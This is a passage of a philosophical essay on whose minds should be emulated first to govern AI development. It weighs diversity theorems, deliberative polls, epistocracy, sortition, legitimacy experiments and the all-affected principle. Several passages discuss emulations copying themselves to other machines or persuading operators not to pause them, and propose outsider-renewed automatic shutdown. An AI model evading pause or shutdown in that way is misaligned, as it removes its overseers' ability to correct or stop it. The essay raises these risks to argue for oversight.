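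An emulation project could run many copies of its best template, which makes the theorem more relevant here than in an ordinary office. But the theorem supports only the conclusion that many copies of the best template may do worse than a mixed group that includes it, not that 50 random people would beat the 50 best people. Emulated copies are also more flexible than the solvers in the theorem. Thompson jokes that ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall of a house, whereas ten copies of a person could agree to paint different walls.

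She also found a mistake in the theorem. If two solutions are equally good, solvers can swap one for the other forever without improving anything, so the theorem needs an extra assumption that no two solutions tie. Even then, it doesn't explain the simulation, because it assumes that groups never get stuck below the best solution. In the simulation, a group that reaches the second-highest of the 2,000 positions will be stuck there unless the highest is within the next 20.

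Thompson thinks that randomness, not diversity, explains why the random group won. When she built groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Defenders have mostly concentrated on this part of her critique. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result and that the dispute is over how to measure diversity. Thompson's lists seem to support him, because Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers place by place. It treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both solvers get stuck in the same places. Because it ignores the number of different steps, the measure is a poor test of whether variety helps.

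The theorem itself has fared worse. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions behind it, including an unlimited supply of clones, and shows that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considers more realistic. He also objects to the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of the theorem to argue for democracy, because its assumptions imply that the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously, and no parliament does that. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a separate replication and reaches a milder conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but Hong and Page's models don't give reliable evidence of when.

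Even a sound version of the result wouldn't automatically favour a representative panel. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a press release about the 2004 paper, explains that diversity in the paper meant different ways of tackling a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience. A panel that matched the world's population would probably have some of this variety, but so would a vetted team of a biologist, a lawyer, a farmer and a software engineer.

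Whether experts judge better also depends on the kind of task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier research which found that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while individual ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. That favours experts for most AI safety research. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups also have trouble with complex problems where nobody can easily show that an answer is right.

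### What happens when ordinary people study a question

Panel members could deliberate before they vote. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, let them study and discuss the issues, and then survey them again. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions but didn't take part.

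The participants received arguments for and against 47 policies. They discussed these in groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained to hide their own views, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They privately rated each policy from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions, and some opinions changed a great deal. Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the policies, and the two parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of those.

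| Policy | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group hardly changed. Republicans became more sympathetic to immigrants and Democrats became warier of expensive programmes, so the organisers probably didn't just steer everyone towards one party. Each party's supporters also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale.

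This is good evidence that ordinary people will change their minds when they hear the other side, but much weaker evidence that they judge better afterwards. Fishkin and colleagues did record what participants learned, but someone can know more about savings bonds and still be wrong about them, and there are no known correct answers to check their views against. Fishkin and colleagues recommend deliberation as a way to find out what the public would want if it were well informed, and leave it to other theorists to argue that deliberation finds the truth.

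Discussion can also push people further apart. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when people who lean the same way talk, they hear mostly arguments for their own side and become more extreme. The organisers in Dallas tried to prevent this by mixing the groups, balancing the briefing papers and never asking for a show of hands, but the parties still ended up very slightly further apart on whether to expand oil and gas production. A vetted group of like-minded people would have less protection from this, because nobody in it would argue the other side with any conviction.

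Educated or confident members may dominate a panel, as English speakers seemed to in the 2021 Global Assembly. If 13 people each have an independent 55% chance of being right, their majority is right 64% of the time. If ten of them follow the majority of three fluent speakers who are no better informed, that drops to 57%.

A panel's conclusions also depend on who writes its briefing papers, because the writers choose which options people discuss, as the Global Assembly's advisers did. The papers don't account for all of the change in opinion, though. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information barely changed their opinions. The conclusions also depend on who attends. America in One Room recruited only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part in deciding what should happen to undocumented immigrants,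 although some participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances.

Emulation would allow a much better test of briefing papers. Two rival teams could each write a set, and the operators could give one set to a panel of emulations and the other to an exact copy of the same panel. If the panels reached opposite conclusions, the papers would have made the decision. Ordinary panels can't do this, because the same people can't hear about an issue for the first time twice. (The copies would have to agree to it, and someone would have to decide what happened to them afterwards.)

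Opinions may also drift back. Fishkin and colleagues found in follow-up surveys that some effects had faded, although voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), which makes teaching material about public policy, presents the participants as having returned to their old views. This wouldn't matter much for a panel that made one decision and dissolved. If a panel of emulations ran for years, its members would have to keep hearing from people they disagreed with, or they might end up acting on the opinions they arrived with.

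### Questions of fact and questions of ends

Condorcet's theorem only makes sense if one answer is correct, whatever the group decides. That is clearly true of questions of fact, such as whether a safety test would detect a deceptive AI. It's less clear for questions about what is worth wanting. If 60 people want a future with billions of emulations and 40 want one with very few, the 40 may be mistaken, or the two sides may just want different things.

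Hong and Page's theorem assumes even more agreement. Romaniega stresses that every solver has to rank all the possible solutions in the same order. The solvers differ in how they search for the best one. Neither result can show that a large or varied group is better at choosing ends unless there is already a correct answer about which ends to choose.

People can check expertise about facts. Someone can look up every day on which a weather forecaster predicted a 70% chance of rain and count how often it rained. Selectors could give AI safety researchers problems with known answers and see who solves them. A project could therefore roughly estimate a figure like the 80% in the jury calculations for technical questions, but no one knows how to calculate it for questions about which ends to pursue.

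### Whether anyone is a moral expert

People who believe in moral expertise usually start with the skills involved. Moral mistakes often come from getting the facts wrong, overlooking those affected, or applying a principle to strangers but not to oneself. Someone with training and plenty of time should make fewer of these mistakes. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, and a minority argued that it was wrong. If the minority was right, some people judged that question better than their neighbours. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer however many people took part, because large groups share moral mistakes just as they share misleading evidence.

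Sceptics reply that selectors can't recognise moral experts without already knowing the answers. We admire the opponents of slavery because we agree with them, but a selector in a slave-owning society who used the same method would have picked slavery's defenders. Trained people also disagree, as philosophers do about eating meat. Some sceptics go further and deny that moral questions have correct answers, which would leave experts nothing to know. Selectors can't use good behaviour as a test either, since professional ethicists behave no better than other professors.

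The lack of an independent check is a much more serious objection than disagreement, since economists disagree too and some of them still know more than others. Selectors can partly get around this lack by testing separately whether a candidate understands the facts, notices when two of their own principles conflict, and can state an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepts. Somebody who fails all three tests is probably a poor judge of moral questions. But two candidates could pass all three and still want completely different futures, and selectors have no test for which of them is right. So moral experts may well exist, but if a project claimed to have found ten of them, its choices would mostly reflect who agreed with its selectors.

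The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a jury theorem doesn't need moral facts that exist independently of people. If a society had already settled on certain principles, a vote could be right or wrong about what those principles required. This might work for a question such as whether to torture an emulation, but it works less well for how many copies one person may make, because no society has had to settle that.

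### What the first emulations would have to decide

If the emulation-first strategy is meant to make other AI safe, the emulations would at first spend most of their time on technical questions, where experts have an advantage and other people can check at least some of the results. They would also have to make estimates, such as how soon a rival project will finish, and a varied group might do better at these than a few specialists.

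The decisions with permanent effects would be different, because most of them depend on both facts and ends. Suppose the emulations have designed a powerful AI that could prevent nearly all deaths. Their best researchers estimate a 5% chance that switching it on now would kill everyone, and a 3% chance if they wait a year and run more tests. About 60 million people would die during that year, but reducing the risk by two percentage points would prevent about 160 million expected deaths, so someone who wants only to minimise expected deaths among people alive today would wait. Someone who also cares about all the people who might live later would accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. A third person might think that no group has the right to take a 3% risk of killing everyone, however long it has spent on tests.

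Experts should estimate the 5% and the 3%, and a thousand randomly chosen people would probably do it badly. But being good at those estimates doesn't help anyone choose between the three positions, or decide who gets emulated next, how much copying to allow, and whether the first group should ever give up its power. Those choices could lock in a particular future, and nobody can show that a vetted group would judge them better.

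## Whether expertise gives a right to decide

Even if someone showed that ten vetted people were better than anyone else at judging what is worth wanting, those ten would still need a reason why everyone else should obey them. Political philosophers discuss this question in their work on epistocracy, a system in which those who know more hold more political power. They mostly debate who should vote, but much of what they say also applies to choosing whose minds to emulate.

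### The right to competent rulers

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) starts from criminal trials. He imagines a jury that convicts without considering the evidence, another that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and a jury of Christians that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. In his view, the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and a government that knowingly enforced them would act unjustly, even if the defendant were guilty.

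Brennan draws a general rule from this, the competence principle. Under this principle, nobody may use force to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, on the basis of a decision by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. The same applies if competent people decide incompetently. Governments make decisions with these effects all the time, and voters choose governments, so Brennan concludes that voters must be competent too. He suggests an exam, like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates.

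The principle fits a group of emulations better than an electorate. Some of Brennan's critics accept a right to a competent jury but deny a right to a competent electorate, because enforcing it would be too burdensome to justify by the harm it would prevent. An emulation project would have to test only the people it might scan, so that reply gives little support to an unscreened lottery. But Brennan blames voters' ignorance partly on how little one vote matters, which gives them little reason to study, and a member of a panel of 100 would have a strong reason to.

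But the principle sets only a minimum standard of competence. Brennan stresses that he is claiming only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. If half the world's adults passed a fair test, nearly 3 billion people would qualify, and the principle would give no reason to prefer one group of ten of them over another.

Brennan's defence of the exam also relies on features that a vetted group lacks. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people could object to any exam and that this makes it somewhat unjust, but he replies that it would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which also draws a rough line between competent and incompetent people. However, teenagers grow up and people who fail an exam can study and retake it, while someone who misses out on one of ten permanent places has no second chance. Brennan also worries that a governing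 party might use the exam to exclude its opponents, so he suggests trying it first in a single American state, such as New Hampshire. Permanent control of the world can't be tested in one place first. A project could run its first emulations for a few years without giving them any outside power, but they might behave differently once they had some.

*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that the competence voters need depends on how much their decision matters. If that is right, a permanent decision about everyone's future might require more competence than anybody has. The competence principle would then be a reason to keep both laureates and randomly chosen farmers from making such decisions, at least until people understood such decisions much better. Brennan's version of the principle allows for this, because it leaves open whether there should be any bosses.

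### Rule justified by its results

Some philosophers think that the right system of government is whichever one produces the best results, and that nobody has a basic right to a share in ruling other people. On this view, if ten wise emulations would produce a better future than a panel of 1,000, the ten should be in charge, and the people left out lose nothing they were entitled to.

If the ten would save a billion lives that the panel would lose, insisting on the panel for the sake of form seems perverse. But the argument depends on a forecast of how ten people would behave for a very long time in circumstances nobody has experienced. Even Brennan, who compares familiar kinds of government, admits he doesn't know for sure that an exam would improve results.

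It's hard to establish even that competent people decide better on average. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare competence to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because they usually start taking them when their risk is already high. Similarly, whatever leads people to become competent might also make them choose badly.

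Suppose political knowledge adds ten percentage points to anyone's chance of choosing well. Members of well-connected social circles are more likely to have this knowledge, but they share their circle's prejudices, so without it they would choose well only 50% of the time. Everyone else would choose well 65% of the time without it. The knowledgeable members of those circles would then choose well 60% of the time, which is still worse than the people they would replace. These figures are invented, and the real difference could go the other way. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that nobody has good grounds for expecting the competent to do better, and they say this isn't an argument for letting everyone vote.

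Their objection applies when selectors infer from people's qualifications that they will decide well, but not when selectors can check the decisions themselves, as with technical problems that have known answers. It is much more serious for decisions about which goals to pursue, because there selectors have only the qualifications to go on.

### Estlund's objection

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the answers than others, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. An expert who wants to rule still has to answer the question "what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate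 comes mainly from the patient's consent.

*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a Cato Unbound essay from a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, gives a religious example. If knowing best were enough to give someone a right to rule, people could settle whether Catholics had that right by deciding whether Catholicism was correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to make that judgment. The reasoning is no better when applied to economists, and it would be no better for AI safety researchers.

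In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund accepts some bosses, but only if the justification for their power is acceptable to all qualified points of view. He doesn't give a full list of what disqualifies a view, but he excludes crazy and vicious ones, so a racist can't block a law by refusing to accept that people are equal. A mistaken view can still qualify, so an atheist's objection to Catholic rule counts even if Catholicism is true.

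For a vetted group, this condition separates technical authority from political authority. People of almost any religion or politics could accept that someone who keeps finding hidden faults in AI systems is good at finding them, but they have much less reason to accept that this person should decide how many emulations may exist. If selectors use the character tests to reject people who care about tradition, a devout Muslim who is neither crazy nor vicious has an obvious objection to the result.

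Estlund also worries about hidden biases. Caplan had adjusted his research for race, class, gender and religion, because any of these might explain why educated people think differently. Estlund replied that other traits could go with education and do more harm than the education does good. He didn't claim to know of any, but he thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect them. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe this demographic objection as one of two standard reasons for rejecting epistocracy, the other being that reasonable people will disagree about who is competent.

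Brennan replies persuasively that one could just as reasonably suspect adults of sharing a bias against children, since adults can leave children with large public debts, yet few people would abolish the voting age for that reason. A panel chosen by lot is open to the same suspicion, because people who accept a fatal scan could easily share other unusual traits. If every arrangement fails this test, it can't help anyone choose between them.

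It is more useful to compare arrangements by how many reasonable objections they would attract and how much recourse they leave the objectors. A lottery does better here because it doesn't declare anyone fitter to rule than anyone else. Screening out a few people who have tried to seize power by force would probably attract fewer objections than ranking everybody and keeping the top ten.

But Estlund doesn't think a fair lottery is enough either. Flipping a coin between two laws is fair, but hardly anyone would feel bound by the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial, in which a verdict binds people even when it's wrong, because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make the right verdict more likely. A panel of templates would likewise need a procedure that outsiders could recognize as likely to produce decent decisions. The procedure would have to be better than chance and at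 least as accurate as any other widely acceptable procedure, but it needn't be the most accurate one available.

*Authority and Expertise* offers a way to resist epistocracy without relying on what everyone could accept. It treats an expert's authority as a remedy for other people's unreliability, justified only if those people would do better by following the expert. Patients may do better by following a good doctor, but it's much less clear that people would do better by following emulations that think ten times faster than they do, because they might have no way of noticing when it had stopped being a good idea.

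### Authorisation, accountability and resemblance

A group might also claim a right to decide because it represents everybody else. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four meanings of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Formalistic representation concerns how someone gets the power to act for others (authorisation) and how they answer for what they do with it (accountability). A descriptive representative resembles the people they represent, a symbolic one stands for them as a monarch might stand for a country, and a substantive one acts in their interests.

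In Pitkin's terms, a panel chosen by lot resembles the public, at least when it is drawn, but isn't accountable to it. A vetted group would get its power from the people who selected it and probably wouldn't resemble the public much. Its supporters could still hope for substantive representation, meaning that the group would act in the public's interest, as a wise guardian can for a child who didn't choose them. But the comparison is limited, because guardians answer to courts and children eventually take over their own affairs.

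Emulation makes it less clear what anyone has authorised. Voters who put one woman on a panel haven't obviously agreed to 1,000 copies of her, or to whatever a copy believes after running for ten years. A referendum could approve the selection method and limits on copying and running speed, but it would have to happen before anybody knew what the emulations were like.

Both plans lack accountability if nobody can remove the emulations. Early emulations could be easier to remove than a president, because the operators could pause the computer. But then the operators would hold the final power, and they would need authorisation and accountability too. This check would also fail if the emulations copied themselves elsewhere or persuaded the operators not to pause them. A project should probably worry about who can pause the emulations at least as much as about whom to scan.

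### Lafont's objection

Supporters of sortition often say that a panel decides what the whole public would decide if everyone had time to study the issue. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this gives people outside the panel no reason to obey its decisions. A panel may resemble the public when it first meets, but the more its members learn, the less their opinions match everyone else's.

In America in One Room, the deliberative poll in Dallas, support for admitting fewer refugees fell sharply among the Republicans who took part but hardly changed among Republicans at home. If the participants had been able to set refugee policy, the Republicans at home would have had to accept a decision most of them opposed, on the grounds that they would have supported it if they had taken part. Perhaps they would have, but no individual could be sure of that. Lafont calls this blind deference. She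 thinks people who want better policies have to persuade the public, however long it takes, and can't use a panel as a shortcut.

Ballange (2024) describes a milder case, in which a randomly selected panel studies a pension reform and sends voters a short summary of the best arguments before a referendum. Voters still have to decide whether to trust the panel, and Ballange wants better communication between the panel and voters. But a voter who doesn't trust the summary can ignore it and vote as they like.

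Lafont's objection is more serious for emulations with final power. At ten times human speed, members could hold 20 years of discussion in two calendar years, and nobody outside would have followed it. Their conclusions might be excellent and still look bizarre to everyone else. The same problem affects any appeal to people's extrapolated volitions, which may be nothing like what they want now.

Representatives can know more than the public and still be legitimate. Members of parliament spend years on subjects that most voters ignore, and few people think this makes their laws illegitimate. But voters can remove them, and opposition parties have a reason to explain what is wrong with a bill. The objection therefore applies mainly to a panel that has the last word, and less to one that gives its reasons and lets other people decide.

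### What people say they would accept

Whether people accept a group's rule, known as its perceived legitimacy, might not match whether the group has a right to rule. Researchers study perceived legitimacy by describing an invented decision to people, randomly varying how it was made, and asking whether it was fair or acceptable.

People judge a decision mostly by whether it goes their way. In two experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went in their favour, but that having influence over it generally made no difference. Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä asked 1,243 people in Finland about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. The outcome again mattered most, but involving experts or citizens also made the decision seem more legitimate. Giving reasons for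 the decision didn't make it seem more legitimate, and may have widened the gap in perceived legitimacy between people who liked the result and people who didn't.

Who decides still matters to some extent. In a Norwegian experiment published in 2018, Sveinung Arnesen and Yvette Peters found that people were more willing to accept decisions from a body that resembled society. People also distinguish between kinds of expert. In early 2025, researchers showed 2,546 Finns policy proposals from a university research group, a think tank or the government. Compared with the government acting alone, the university group often increased legitimacy, while the think tank made little difference. People might see a vetted group chosen by a private company as more like the think tank than the university group.

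In two studies published in 2025, people wanted citizens, experts and politicians all to take part in decisions. They gave citizens the largest say on ideological issues and experts the largest say on technical ones, which is roughly the division of work that Estlund's condition implies for a group of emulations. In an experiment in Italy, people preferred to settle divisive policies by referendum, though they also liked parliament to consult experts before deciding.

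The most relevant experiment for a representative panel is Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (2025), which tested what happens when a panel isn't quite representative. Germann asked 1,308 people in Ireland whether they supported a basic income of €200 a week, then had them read that parliament had decided against their wishes. Some read that parliament had acted alone, and others that it had followed the advice of a randomly selected panel. Germann varied the panel's make-up and told people exactly how far it differed from the population.

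| Panel that advised parliament | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Graduates over-represented by 5 points | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Graduates over-represented by 20 points | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| The other side over-represented by 5 points | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| The other side over-represented by 20 points | −0.01 | −0.01 |

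The changes are relative to parliament acting alone, and 0.17 is about 60% of a standard deviation, which is large for this sort of experiment. A representative panel made losing much easier to accept, but a bias of five points removed at least about half of that gain. When the other side was overrepresented by 20 points, losing was about as hard to accept as it was with no panel. Graduates disliked having too many graduates on the panel about as much as everyone else did, so even people who resemble a vetted group might not want it to decide.

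This is a problem for a panel of people who would accept a fatal scan, because their views on whether an emulation is worth dying for could differ from the public's by far more than 20 points. But the experiment probably overstates how much people would notice. The panel that Ireland convened from 2016 to 2018 had too many middle-class and highly educated members, and Germann notes that the Irish media hardly discussed this.

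Parliament also made the final decision in every version of the story. Germann, Marien and Muradova found in *Scaling Up* (2022) that the benefit can disappear if parliament ignores the panel. So an advisory panel would add little to the legitimacy of a group of emulations that felt free to disregard it.

People don't automatically trust such panels. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics* (2021), Már and Gastil surveyed people in three American states that had used them. On average, people were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Poorer people trusted them more than richer people did, and people of colour more than white people did. That is mildly encouraging, since those who trusted the panels more are also the people a vetted group would be most likely to leave out.

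None of these experiments involved an irreversible decision. People who lose a vote on basic income know there will be another election, and they might be much less tolerant of losing if they didn't.

### Three proposals that went to a vote

Real votes on assemblies' proposals are rarer, but more was at stake in them. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens chosen by lot to review its voting system. Germann reports that just 7% of the people invited had agreed to take part. The members recommended a form of proportional representation by 146 votes to 7. In the 2005 referendum 57.7% of voters supported it, but the government had set a threshold of 60%, so the proposal failed. Surveys from the campaign suggest that some supporters knew little about the new system but trusted it because ordinary people had designed it. That trust didn't last, and when the province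 voted on the same system again in 2009, only 39% were in favour.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, which surprised many politicians. A parliamentary committee then studied the issue, parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The public voted on a different question, but the results were close, so the assembly's opinion doesn't seem to have drifted far from the public's, despite Lafont's worry. In March 2024, however, voters rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting against. The government had changed the wording that assembly proposed.

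In 2020, 78% of Chilean voters backed writing a new constitution, and the following year Chileans elected a convention of 155 members to write it. The election gave the convention authorisation, and its members resembled the population fairly well, with almost equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. But turnout in that election was little more than 40%. When voting became compulsory for the final referendum in September 2022, about 86% took part and 62% rejected the draft. A second elected body with very different politics wrote another draft, and voters rejected that as well.

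These cases are too few to show that lotteries produce more acceptable proposals than elections, and too different, because abortion, voting systems and entire constitutions aren't equally easy to agree on. Chile does show that voters can authorise people to draft a constitution and then reject what they write. If its convention had been a group of emulations with permanent power, the constitution that 62% of voters rejected would have come into force.

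A final vote gave the public some control in all three places, whoever had written the proposal. The threshold for passing matters a great deal, because British Columbia kept its old voting system even though most voters chose the new one. An emulation project could also put its permanent decisions to a public vote, if it had time to hold one and the emulations would accept losing.

### Acting without consent in an emergency

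There might not be time to ask everyone for consent. Suppose a group of emulations learns that a rival project will switch on a dangerous AI in three weeks, and that a worldwide vote would take a year. Most people think a neighbour may break down a door to put out a fire without asking the owner. If everyone might die, it seems odd to demand more consent than in the case of a fire.

Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for people to refuse an authority, it can have authority over them as though they had agreed. He calls this normative consent. He imagines a place without criminal courts, where some people set up a fair system of jury trials. It would be wrong for their neighbours to reject it, so the system has authority over them too. By the same reasoning, the first group able to stop a catastrophe might have authority to do so even though nobody had voted for it.

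But the jury system has this authority partly because any reasonable person can see that it tends to reach the right verdict. A group whose members and reasoning are secret doesn't meet that condition. Estlund's claim also covers only authority, not coercion or other invasive acts, so it couldn't justify scanning people who ought to have volunteered but didn't.

The emergency argument is weakest as a reason to choose templates without consulting anyone. If human emulation takes decades to develop, the project will have plenty of time to consult people. Judging by the two global citizens' assemblies, consulting a panel about the selection rules would take a few months and cost around a million dollars. A sudden breakthrough could shorten the timetable, but the project could still agree the rules beforehand.

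The argument is better suited to a sudden threat after the emulations are running. Even then, people who gain power from an emergency have a reason to see one, and two rival projects might each describe the other as the catastrophe. Suppose that waiting a week for outsiders to check the evidence would add one percentage point to the risk of disaster, and that acting wrongly would be about as bad as the disaster. If there is a 5% chance that the group is mistaken or dishonest and that the outsiders would notice, it's better to wait. If the chance is 0.1%, it's better to act, but the group is badly placed to estimate that chance.

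In an emergency, a consul of the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator to deal with a particular problem, such as a war. The dictator was supposed to step down when it was over, or after six months at most. This worked for a long time. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them, so no one could enforce the rules anymore.

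Emergency powers for emulations would need similar limits and a better way to enforce them. Somebody outside the group should decide whether there is an emergency and what the group may do. The time limit should take account of speed, because six months in office could amount to five years for a fast emulation. The computers could shut down automatically unless outsiders renewed their permission to run. Then nobody would have to take power away from the emulations, which might be impossible by that stage. The shutdown would still fail if the emulations had copied themselves to other machines.

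Emergency powers should cover only what is needed to deal with the threat. Disabling a rival's AI might be irreversible, but it would leave most other choices open. Deciding who else gets emulated, or how many copies each person may have, could nearly always wait for a vote. If a group said those decisions were also urgent, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its account of the emergency.

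## People left out of the choice

A public vote on permanent decisions needs an electorate, and each existing electorate covers only one country. Many democratic theorists start instead from the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

### The all-affected principle

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it back to Justinian's code of Roman law. It illustrates the idea with a novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. Only the authorities in Texas and Washington could legally stop him, and they don't. Under the principle, people everywhere should have a say. A company that planned to emulate ten people of its own choosing would be in much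 the same position as the billionaire.

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but some of its implications troubled him. A Latin American friend once told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin concludes that, in principle, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything. Suppose a council must choose between a project that would change only Anna's life and one that would change only Ben's. If only people whose lives actually change may vote, the council has to know the result before it can list the voters. It makes more sense to let both vote, because the decision could affect either of them.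 But the council could spend the same money on almost anything, so its decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin admits that giving everyone a vote is impractical and wants institutions that come as close as they can.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that people liked the all-affected principle because it seemed to show where one electorate should end and another begin. If Goodin is right, an ideal world has no such boundaries, and no one can use the principle to draw the ones that real institutions need.

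Lagerspetz also thinks including too many people can do harm. He imagines a decision that matters to 1,000 people but not to another million who can also vote. Goodin expects people with nothing at stake to vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz answers that real people vote on prejudice, or because they disapprove of how their neighbours live. But even random votes wouldn't reliably cancel out. With a million coin-flip votes, one side typically wins by several hundred votes or more, so the 1,000 would lose about 16% of the time even if they all agreed. If each of the million had a 50.1% chance of voting against them, they would lose about 84% of the time.

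These replies are weak when the decision is whom to emulate first. If values set early on could become permanent, everyone alive has a stake, so a worldwide electorate would include no one unaffected. Goodin's conclusion looks absurd for a parking rule but reasonable here. People can have a say in the selection rules without becoming templates, so a project wouldn't have to scan everyone. Lagerspetz's worry would apply again later, for example if a world majority could overrule an island that wanted no emulations on its territory.

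*Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) discusses the main rival principle, that everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it. Olympe de Gouges used this reasoning during the French Revolution, arguing that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. If the first emulations could end up governing everyone, both principles include everybody alive, even though this one might seem to give a narrower electorate.

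People could still disagree about how much each vote should count. Angell and Huseby compare several answers in *The All Affected Principle*. If votes were proportional to how much a decision affects someone, a ten-year-old's vote would probably count for more than a seventy-year-old's, because the child has longer to live with the result. Another option gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them choose how to divide it among decisions. But if one decision could settle the future, most people would put all their voting power into it and end up with equal votes anyway.

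People who have power may resist giving others a say. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were in no hurry to extend it to the poor. His *Global democracy* (2010) points out that mass voting rights came late within individual countries too, so a worldwide vote may be a poor place to start. Fung and Gray list weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak at hearings and a duty on decision-makers to review how their plans affect people. A project could offer those even if governments blocked a vote.

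### Yudkowsky's case for counting everyone alive

In his 2004 proposal, Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate the wishes of all living people. He later developed his reasons in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI safety. His most basic reason is fairness. Programmers who extrapolated only their friends' wishes would wrong everyone else, and being a programmer doesn't entitle someone to a larger vote.

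To test whether a rule is fair, Yudkowsky imagines asking other people for advice and deleting their own names from their suggestions. Someone who thinks he should own the world then has nothing useful to recommend. Yudkowsky also imagines cautious al-Qaeda programmers deciding what to tell an atheist American Jew who is about to build the AI. They would like him to favour Islam, but he would never agree. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world, and they would have to admit that the same advice applies to them.

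This argument works well against anyone who wants to favour particular people. It is less effective against a general standard such as "choose the wisest", because each side can expect its own people to meet it. Yudkowsky answers that even the wisest people might not be good enough without further extrapolation, and that an AI that can extrapolate them might as well extrapolate everyone. His answer doesn't apply to brain emulation, which skips the extrapolation. An emulation project therefore has a better excuse for being selective about who holds power, though not for ignoring everyone else's interests.

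Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting point. As in the argument over Nobel laureates, rival projects have less reason to race if they all promise to count everyone. This helps only if rivals believe the promise. An emulation project would find it harder to convince them, because the people it scanned could change the plan once they had power.

His remaining reason is that "everyone alive" is the simplest group to agree on, because any narrower one invites an argument about who else deserves a place. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes and not Bob's. She can win over Carol by arguing that her wishes are closer to Carol's than Bob's are, but Carol would do better still if the AI counted Carol's own wishes directly.

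### Children, uncontacted peoples, the dead and animals

Very young children and uncontacted peoples can't vote for or against an AI project, but Yudkowsky would count them. He thinks it is worse to ignore powerless people who are alive than powerless people who are dead. These children and peoples will live in the future that the AI shapes, and their relatives might be angry if it left them out. Including them also keeps the rule for who counts simple. He would even count cryonics patients, if reviving them proved possible.

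He would leave out the dead at first. The AI could add them later if most living people, after enough thought, wanted it to. He gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who can't complain about having to wait.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. Humans might be wrong to think that animals matter morally in a way that warrants including them, and including them from the start could make that mistake permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. But he concedes that reasons like these would equally allow the programmers to leave out the rest of humanity, since they could tell themselves that their own extrapolated wishes would include everyone if that turned out to be right.

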